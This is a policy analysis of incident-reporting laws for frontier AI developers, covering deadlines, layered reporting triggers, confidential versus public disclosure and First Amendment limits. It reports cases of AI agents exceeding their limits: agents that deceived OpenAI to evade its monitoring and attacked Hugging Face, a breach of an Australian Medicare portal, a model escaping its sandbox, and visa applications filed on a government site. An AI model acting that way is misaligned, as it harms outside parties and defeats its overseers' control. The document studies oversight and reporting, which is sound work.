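Disclosure took much longer in the Medicare case. OpenAI's agents got into a portal for Australia's public health insurance scheme on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government heard on 10 September, 84 days after the agents got in.

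MeriTalk (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete applications for temporary visas through the State Department's website during testing. The agents submitted some in May and continued until August, which suggests that nobody noticed the early ones or that an attempted fix didn't work. The visa case became public in October, at least 123 days after the May applications, even counting from May 31.

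Few of the existing rules clearly cover any of the three incidents. Under the state definition, the best argument for including the Hugging Face incident is that some agents deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring. OpenAI would have had to decide whether this showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", a judgement that the Institute for Law & AI thinks developers can't make with confidence. The Medicare breach would qualify only with evidence of similar deception, or of injury or enormous damage. The visa applications led the White House to demand reports, but they are the hardest to fit into any of the definitions, because filling in a government form isn't obviously a cyberattack.

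### Slow detection and slow reporting

The next table assumes that all three incidents counted under every rule, that every rule was in force, and that the clock started when the company knew its model was responsible. For the visa case, it also assumes that Anthropic reported on 9 October, the day of the White House's demand.

| Deadline | Hugging Face: report due | Medicare portal: report due | Visa applications: earliest day Anthropic could have learned and still been on time |
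| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 72 hours (New York, Illinois) | 23 July | 4 August to 3 September | 6 October |
| 5 days (EU Code, cybersecurity breach) | 25 July | 6 August to 5 September | 4 October |
| 7 days (AI Incident Reporting Act, a House bill) | 27 July | 8 August to 7 September | 2 October |
| 15 days (California) | 4 August | 16 August to 15 September | 24 September |

OpenAI's July statement on Hugging Face would have met California's deadline. A 10 September report on the Medicare portal breach would have met it only if OpenAI had learned of the breach on or after 26 August. That report would have missed every shorter deadline, whenever in August OpenAI found out.

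But detection probably took longer than reporting. OpenAI detected the breach in August, 44 to 74 days after it happened, depending on the day, and the government was told 10 to 40 days after that. A 72-hour reporting rule would have shortened the delay by 7 to 37 days. If OpenAI had found the breach within a week, as it did with Hugging Face, a report under California's slower 15-day rule would have been due on 10 July, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began and 62 days before the Australian government actually heard.

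Starting the clock at the event wouldn't solve this. A 15-day deadline from 18 June would have expired on 3 July, weeks before OpenAI knew it had anything to report. BCLP's summary of the EU Code shows how easily the date of an event gets confused with the date a company learns of it. The summary describes a report as due within 5 days "of a serious cybersecurity breach". Counted from the end of the Hugging Face attack, that deadline would have been 18 July, two days before OpenAI traced the attack. The Code itself counts from awareness, which is fairer to a company that couldn't have known.

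Starting the clock when a company discovers an incident is less fair to everyone else if the company wasn't looking. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that California require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that a company can't benefit from ignorance. This is a good idea, though officials would have to decide what counts as reasonable when a company runs millions of agents.

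A more specific duty would require developers to check their older logs for similar behaviour after each incident, within 30 days for example. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, so it would have had until 19 August to finish. If the June breach had left recognisable traces, the search should have found it, and the date of the search would show whether the company had looked promptly.

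All three state laws also give the public a way to report incidents, so Hugging Face could in principle have told a regulator on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. The regulator could then have asked each large developer to check its logs. A developer that received such a request would find it harder to claim later that it hadn't "discovered" anything. The regulator would have to accept reports from victims who don't know whose model attacked them.

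#### California reconsiders its definition

California's Executive Order N-9-26 directs a state agency to recommend amendments to the law, including a new definition of critical safety incidents that covers loss of control like the Hugging Face breach. The Institute for Law & AI would make weight theft, circumvention of a developer's controls and autonomous cyberattacks reportable as soon as they happen, even if they cause no harm. An investigator can check the logs for these events, but whether catastrophic risk has increased is a matter of opinion.

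The Institute would also apply the duty to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models. SB 53 covers only incidents involving models above its compute threshold, and public data doesn't show whether the main internal model in the Hugging Face attack exceeded it. A compute threshold is less necessary in an incident rule than in a rule about training plans, because an attack provides direct evidence of what the model did.

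### The White House's demand

On 9 October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump had set up five days earlier, told AI companies that disclosure was mandatory. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the directive as telling companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products. The visa case prompted the directive, which was the task force's first "action". The group's leaders warn in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) that they won't tolerate "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action".

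The legal force of this is unclear. No federal law generally requires AI companies to report dangerous behaviour when they find it, and a task force can't create a fine by issuing a statement. The task force didn't discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October, according to a White House account that Stan cites. Two days later its head, Jay Clayton, said it was considering mandatory reporting requirements, which suggests that companies don't already have a legal duty to report.

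The warning might still work, because the government has other ways to pressure AI companies. It buys their products and has already intervened in who gets access to their models. CNA adds that the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that misrepresented its safety by concealing known weaknesses, and that the Justice Department could try to use existing criminal laws. Every state also requires companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal data, and public companies must follow the securities rule on cyber incidents.

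A careful company could not work out from any of this what to report or by when. Agents often do small unauthorised things, and a demand to report "any" rogue behaviour could cover a model that edits the wrong file. Companies would probably report only what they expected officials to hear about anyway.

The task force has 120 days to make its recommendations. MeriTalk links this period to a task force established on 4 October, which would make the deadline 1 February 2027. Stan says the 120 days began when the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which would make the deadline 12 February. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and vice chair, is to build the reporting system for companies. That system will need a clearer starting date than the task force's deadline has.

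A federal system could also replace state reporting. All three state laws let officials designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident rules are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer that follows the designated federal rules then counts as complying with the state's. New York would still get copies of the federal reports at the same time as federal officials. California's law doesn't require this, so its emergency services office might learn of an incident later or not at all. Illinois also requires the federal standard to include outside audits.

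### The bills in Congress

Two proposals would give federal reporting a firmer basis. The draft Great American AI Act includes failure of safeguards and loss of control among its reportable incidents, so it fits the Hugging Face incident, and probably the Medicare breach, much better than the state definitions do. The visa applications might count as a failure of safeguards if Anthropic had safeguards that should have stopped them.

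Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, which sets a 7-day deadline, is broader and also covers attempts to evade human control. The bill excludes some test behaviour, and all three cases involved or may have involved testing, but the exclusion shouldn't matter much here. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking skill inside an isolated environment, but the agents attacked a real company outside it. GPT-5.6 Sol was also on sale by then, and the exclusion doesn't apply to models in production use. In the visa case, the applications reached a real government website. A law could avoid this argument by defining test behaviour to exclude anything that affects anyone outside the test.

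### What incident triggers can't do

Even under a perfect incident rule, the first report comes after something has gone wrong. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days. If OpenAI had known about it from the start and taken the full 72 hours that New York will allow, its report would have arrived as the attack was ending. If model weights are stolen, a fast report can help officials warn likely targets, but it can't get the stolen copy back.

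Under an incident rule, a developer also doesn't have to report a dangerous model until an incident occurs. The rule would not have required a report in August, when OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level.

Near-miss reporting can warn regulators earlier. OpenAI's long-running internal model had already escaped its sandbox to post contest results on GitHub, and the company had paused and restored its use several weeks before 20 July. The post appears to have harmed nobody, so neither the state laws nor the four outcomes in the EU definition clearly covered it. If companies had been required to report near misses within 15 days, a regulator would probably have learned of the escape before agents attacked Hugging Face on 11 July. The regulator could then have asked how OpenAI was isolating its other tests.

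That warning would have been more useful if the regulator could share it with other developers. California can pass incident reports to other parts of government, but SB 53 doesn't provide for alerts to developers with the same weakness. Anthropic has said that its models also broke into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The Institute for Law & AI proposes letting California send confidential alerts to developers, so that one company's accident could lead the others to check their own test environments.

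## Combining triggers, and telling regulators before the public

An incident report comes too late to prevent the first harm, and a notice before training contains little about what the model can do. A law can use several triggers instead of one, each with its own short report, so that the regulator's file on a model grows as the company learns more about it.

The table shows one way to do this, with illustrative deadlines.

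| Report | What triggers it | Deadline | First reader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training notice | The company commits chips or money to a run that it expects to pass the compute threshold | 14 days, and always before the run starts | Regulator |
| Internal-use notice | The company approves a checkpoint for use with tools, or staff first use it for real work | The same day | Regulator |
| Finding report | Evidence that a model may have a listed dangerous ability or tendency | 3 days after the company's determination, and at most 10 days after the first credible evidence | Regulator |
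| Incident report | Reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | Regulator and likely victims |
| Release report | Anyone outside the company is about to get the model for their own work | Before access begins | Regulator, then the public at general release |
| Periodic report | The calendar | Every three months | Regulator |

Suppose a company reserves chips on day −60, starts training on day 0, lets staff use a checkpoint on day 80 and releases the model on day 165. Testers see the first credible sign of a dangerous cyber ability on day 95, and the company confirms it on day 120. The regulator hears about the training run by day −46, about internal use on day 80 and about the ability by day 105. It then has 60 days before release to ask for more tests or better safeguards.

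The training notice can be a page long. Its main use is to open a file, so that officials notice if later reports don't arrive.

### The "earliest of" rule and the duty to update

Several triggers can call for the same information. Under an "earliest of" rule, the company must send that information by the earliest deadline that applies:

due date = min(t₁ + c₁, t₂ + c₂, …)

Here t is the date of each trigger and c is the time allowed after it. The earliest deadline may not come from the first trigger. Suppose a law allows 30 days to send test results after first internal use, but only 3 days after a serious finding. Staff start using the model on day 0, and the company makes a serious finding on day 5. Counting from the first trigger gives day 30, but the earliest deadline is day 8. The phrase "whichever occurs first" could mean either, so a law should refer to deadlines.

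The rule also has to apply separately to each piece of information. If it applied to "the report" as a whole, a company could send a one-page training notice and claim that it had already reported on the model.

A duty to update covers changes between these events. A company should correct its last report when someone relying on it would be wrong about the model's dangerous abilities, its safeguards, who has access to it or how large the training run is. If a company forecast a run of 10^26 operations and then decides to use 3 × 10^26, it should report the change when it makes the decision.

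Extra triggers help most when they depend on different evidence. Suppose a company has a 30% chance of hiding each of three events. If the chances are independent, it hides all three only 2.7% of the time. But if one executive controls all the records, hiding one event makes it easier to hide the others, and the chance of hiding all three could be close to 30%. It therefore helps that chip suppliers know about large training runs, employees know about internal use, and outside testers may know about findings.

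### A developer that never releases

Delaney and Acharya (2025) point out in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that a company whose model speeds up its own research has a good reason to keep the model from competitors. Suppose a company raises $5 billion from investors, trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and uses it only for research, so the company has no customers and almost no revenue.

California's SB 53 covers this company, but the duties that would reveal an internal model apply only to "large" developers. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that the $500 million revenue test includes affiliates and uses revenue from the previous calendar year. This company isn't "large" under that test, so it doesn't have to publish a safety framework or send quarterly summaries. It also doesn't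 have to publish a transparency report unless it deploys the model. The state may hear nothing from the company unless it has an incident that meets the legal definition.

This developer would have to send the training notice first, then the internal-use notice, but only if the law stopped using revenue to decide who must send them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest covering companies based on their annual spending on AI research or computing power. A company with a $5 billion budget would probably qualify in its first year. Their proposal works well for deciding whom to regulate, but it still needs to be paired with dated events, since a company's annual spending doesn't show when it began using a particular model.

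An outsider who suspected such a company would need its chip contracts, cloud bills and access logs to check. Staff are the most likely source, because the model has no customers who might notice something wrong. In November 2026, a panel of experts convened by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended extending the state's whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The change would help because someone who disapproves of a secret project may well have left it.

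### A developer that splits its training runs

Suppose a company wants a model that takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train. One subsidiary trains it for 6 × 10^25 operations and hands the weights to another, which does the rest. The finished model exceeds California's threshold of 10^26 because the count includes later training. But neither subsidiary used 10^26 operations itself, so each could argue that it isn't a frontier developer. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue toward its revenue threshold, but its definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention affiliates' computing power.

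A law can stop this by counting all the computation that went into the weights, whichever affiliate did it. Other splits are harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether computation counts twice when a run fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, and whether failed experiments count at all. They also imagine a developer that uses a regulated model to find a more efficient design, then trains a successor below the threshold. States with the same threshold could answer these questions differently, and companies would have an incentive to choose the answer that kept them just below the threshold.

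No compute rule will catch every case like this, so the finding report shouldn't depend on compute. A company that is already covered because of its spending should have to report a dangerous ability in any general-purpose model it trains, regardless of the model's size.

An auditor could detect a split by comparing the computation a company reports with what its hardware can do. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example could perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations a year. If the company says customers used 30% of this and small experiments 10%, it still has to account for about 7.6 × 10^26 operations, which is enough for seven models at the threshold.

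### A developer that avoids testing

A company that never tests for dangerous abilities has no findings to report, but it still has to file the internal-use notice, because that duty doesn't depend on test results. The notice should list the tests the company ran and the standard ones it skipped. A regulator can compare the list with those from other developers and ask, for example, why this company was the only one that didn't test whether its model could help someone build biological weapons.

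Whistleblowers are in a stronger position here than in most disputes about AI risk, because an employee can report that nobody ran a test without having to judge how dangerous the model is. After release, outside researchers can run the missing tests if the company lets them. Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* notes that a 2025 expert report for California accused companies of discouraging such work by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers. The expert report called for a safe harbour to legally protect people who test models in good faith.

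Independent auditors could do the tests earlier. In their Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues describe the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the power to check them. They conclude that California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. The governor's panel would go further and have companies undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the auditors would give state regulators their unredacted findings. The legislature would have to approve these changes.

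Auditors have their own reasons to go easy on a company. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. The panel recommends that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. Assignment seems the better remedy, because licensed auditors would still want repeat business if companies chose them.

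Audits can also miss unreported approvals by chance. If a company approved 200 models for internal use in a year and failed to report four, an auditor who checked 50 approvals at random would find at least one of the four about 69% of the time. The auditor can find them only if they are on the list being sampled, so the auditor should build that list from access logs, not ask the company for it.

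### The case for confidential notice

Most of these reports should go to a regulator before the public, mainly because of the risk of theft. Delaney and Acharya argue that a foreign government that wanted to match the best American models would have to steal internal ones, because public models are months behind. They mention a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023. If a company publicly announced a powerful unreleased model, thieves would know where to look. Telling the government carries some risk too. Delaney and Acharya also cite a US government staffer who accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in 2025.

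Confidentiality also protects trade secrets and gives rivals less reason to rush. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends sharing information about risks more widely, but sending details of how a company builds its models only to government. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) describes SB 53's trade-secret redactions as a "safety valve" that makes it harder for a company to claim that the state has taken its property.

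During the period before release, which Delaney and Acharya call an "adaptation buffer", cybersecurity firms could also use a new model to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything as good. An immediate public report would shorten that head start.

### The case for telling the public

A confidential system makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. If a company reports a danger and the regulator does nothing, voters can't blame either of them, because they don't know about the report. According to CalMatters (2025), California's incident reports are exempt from public records requests but go to legislators and the governor, possibly with parts removed. From 2027 the state will also publish anonymised summaries, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. These may show that incidents are becoming more common, but a hospital won't be able to use them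 to work out which supplier to question.

Many of the people who have to defend against a model work outside government, including volunteers who maintain software that banks and hospitals rely on, and a regulator can't brief them all privately. The public also can't count on companies to disclose the information voluntarily. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

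Private arrangements also invite distrust. The White House's unpublished framework has no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that advanced models cause before release, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*. Companies at the August briefing couldn't scan or photograph the text, so they have had to rely partly on memory. This distrust is reasonable, because outsiders can't tell whether a company has broken a rule they aren't allowed to read. The federal task force set up in October is building a reporting system, but it is unclear whether the public will see any of the reports.

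### A delay with an end date

Coordinated disclosure in software security offers a working compromise. The person who finds a flaw gives the software's maker a deadline to fix it, and then publishes. Without a deadline, a maker could leave its customers exposed for years while claiming to be working on a fix. Google's Project Zero, which looks for zero-day vulnerabilities, normally allows 90 days, or 7 if attackers are already using the flaw. In 2025 it also began announcing, about a week after contacting a maker, which product has a flaw and when the deadline expires, but not what the flaw is.

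A law could treat a serious finding about an AI model in much the same way. The regulator would get the full report at once. A week later, the public would learn that the company had reported a finding, which field it concerned, such as cyberattacks, and when the company would publish more. The company would publish a redacted account after 90 days, at general release, or when the news leaked, whichever came first. The regulator could extend the delay once, by 30 days, but would have to announce the extension.

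Anthropic would have met this deadline easily with Claude Mythos Preview. If it had reported its zero-day findings on 24 February 2026, the day staff got wide access, the 90 days would have ended on 25 May. Anthropic published its system card 48 days before that. The deadline would matter more for a company that planned to keep its findings from the public.

Disclosing AI capabilities differs from disclosing software flaws in a few ways. Outsiders often find software flaws and can publish them whether or not the maker agrees. With AI models, the developer usually makes the discovery and may prefer silence, so the law has to set the date for disclosure. A software maker can also repair its own product, but when a model can break into other people's software, those people have to make the repairs, and someone has to tell them. Suppose 40 organisations know about a model, and each independently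 has a 1% chance of leaking the news in any month. The chance of at least one leak in three months is 1 − 0.99^120, or about 70%, so a plan that needs secrecy for much longer than three months is unlikely to succeed.

Some dangers can't be repaired. For example, nobody can protect the public against a new virus in 90 days. For biological findings, the company should have to disclose by the end date that the finding exists and what safeguards are around the model, but it should never have to publish the method.

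### The gap between internal and public models

Another worry is that rules like these encourage companies to hold models back. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay written about four months after Mythos Preview entered internal use, argues that this can do harm. It focuses on models that automate AI research. If such a model has bad goals, it may pass them on to its successor while both are still internal, and a safety check at public release would come too late. Delay also gives the public less time to understand the technology and leaves a few people at the company with abilities nobody else has. The essay tentatively recommends against delaying release unless the company also slows development and internal use.

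The essay accepts that early release gives criminals the model sooner and lets competitors use it to speed up their own research, which it considers perhaps the biggest drawback. It still concludes that Anthropic should probably have released Mythos soon after training, because the model didn't pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. That is a very high bar for delaying release, because a model that can find serious flaws in every major operating system could do a lot of damage without causing a global catastrophe.

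The essay lists SB 53's transparency report among the rules that could delay release. Possible delay is a good objection to a law whose main duty starts at release, because a company can avoid the work by keeping its model internal. The objection is much weaker against layered reports. A company that has already reported on internal use and on its findings has written most of the release report, and none of the duties in the table requires it to wait for permission.

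Disclosure can narrow gaps in knowledge of AI capabilities, but not in access to them. According to the essay, even giving a model to selected partners loses most of the benefits of a full release, and a written notice provides fewer still.

### Can regulators read it all?

Suppose 15 companies each send 2 training notices, 6 internal-use notices, 9 finding reports, 2 release reports and 4 periodic reports a year. That makes 345 documents. If officials spend an average of 15 hours on each, including follow-up questions, the work takes about 5,200 hours a year and requires three full-time staff.

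Incident reports are harder to predict. Help Net Security reports 362 AI incidents in one public database for 2025, up from 233 the year before, and a separate OECD count reached 435 in a single month at the start of 2026. These figures include minor failures that no frontier law would cover, but a law that defined "incident" too broadly could produce reports in similar numbers.

Finding three people who understand the reports is hard. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* says that the officials who receive reports need technical skill, good information security, the power to act and independence. It suggests sending biological findings to a biosecurity agency and cyber findings to a cybersecurity agency, which would help because those agencies already employ specialists. Early in 2026, California's Office of Emergency Services had contact details on its website but no official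 reporting system, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined that office. Another has joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI, so the state is competing with the companies it regulates for the same few experts.

### Conflicting clocks

A company that operates in several states already has different deadlines for the same incident, and a federal rule might add another. The governor's panel wants to shorten California's deadline for critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. That would be shorter than New York's 72 hours, but it may not be stricter in practice, because California's deadline runs from when a company "discovers" an incident, and the law doesn't define "discovers". Mondaq advises company lawyers to define it themselves.

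In the earlier example, alerts come on 1 March and a committee confirms the incident on 22 March. California's new deadline would be 3 March if "discovering" an incident meant having reason to believe it had happened. If it meant confirming the incident, the deadline would be 24 March, well after the 4 March deadline under New York's reasonable-belief wording. California would gain more by adopting that wording than by cutting 13 days from its deadline.

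The "earliest of" rule can also resolve conflicts between governments' deadlines. States and federal agencies could accept one common form, which a company would send to all of them by the earliest deadline any of them set. The company would do the work once, and every regulator would hear by its own legal deadline. One state might still require reports of an event that another doesn't, but the company could state the facts on the form and each government could apply its own definition.

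### Free speech

In the United States, a company can argue that a disclosure law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards that a court might apply:

- Strict scrutiny requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest, and few laws survive it.
- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary.
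- The *Zauderer* test, named after a Supreme Court case, is the most lenient. It allows a state to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures that are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled on two of the state's climate disclosure laws on 9 November 2026. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* reports that the state can require large companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It probably can't require them to disclose their suppliers' and customers' emissions, or to make subjective predictions about the financial risks of climate change. The vote was 2 to 1, and further appeals are possible.

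A developer's training dates, computing power and test scores resemble a company's own emissions. A forecast of catastrophic risk looks more like the climate predictions that the court rejected. This is a problem for SB 53, which makes large developers publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. What other people might do with a model falls in between, because the harm depends on them but the ability belongs to the developer's own product.

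A more direct test is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March a district judge refused to block the law, but warned that there was a distinct possibility xAI would win later. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the appeal judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case at a hearing on 18 November. A broad ruling for xAI could still affect the frontier AI laws in all three states, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

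Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts, not judgements, and to connect each disclosure to a company's products where they can. Legislators can apply this advice to most of the layered reports. A public report can give a model's scores, the number of attempts and the safeguards in place without the company having to judge whether the model threatens civilisation. A finding report needs more judgement, but the regulator can reduce the amount needed by setting the reportable score in advance.

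Keeping reports confidential probably helps a disclosure law survive in court, but doesn't guarantee it. The Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online services assess the risks their products pose to children, even though companies had to give those assessments only to the state. A public reporting requirement may be hardest to defend when the developer never releases its model. The judge in the xAI case treated training-data summaries as commercial speech because they help people compare models on the market, and an unreleased model isn't on the market. A state would be on firmer legal ground if it required such a developer to publish only a few plain facts and report everything else confidentially.
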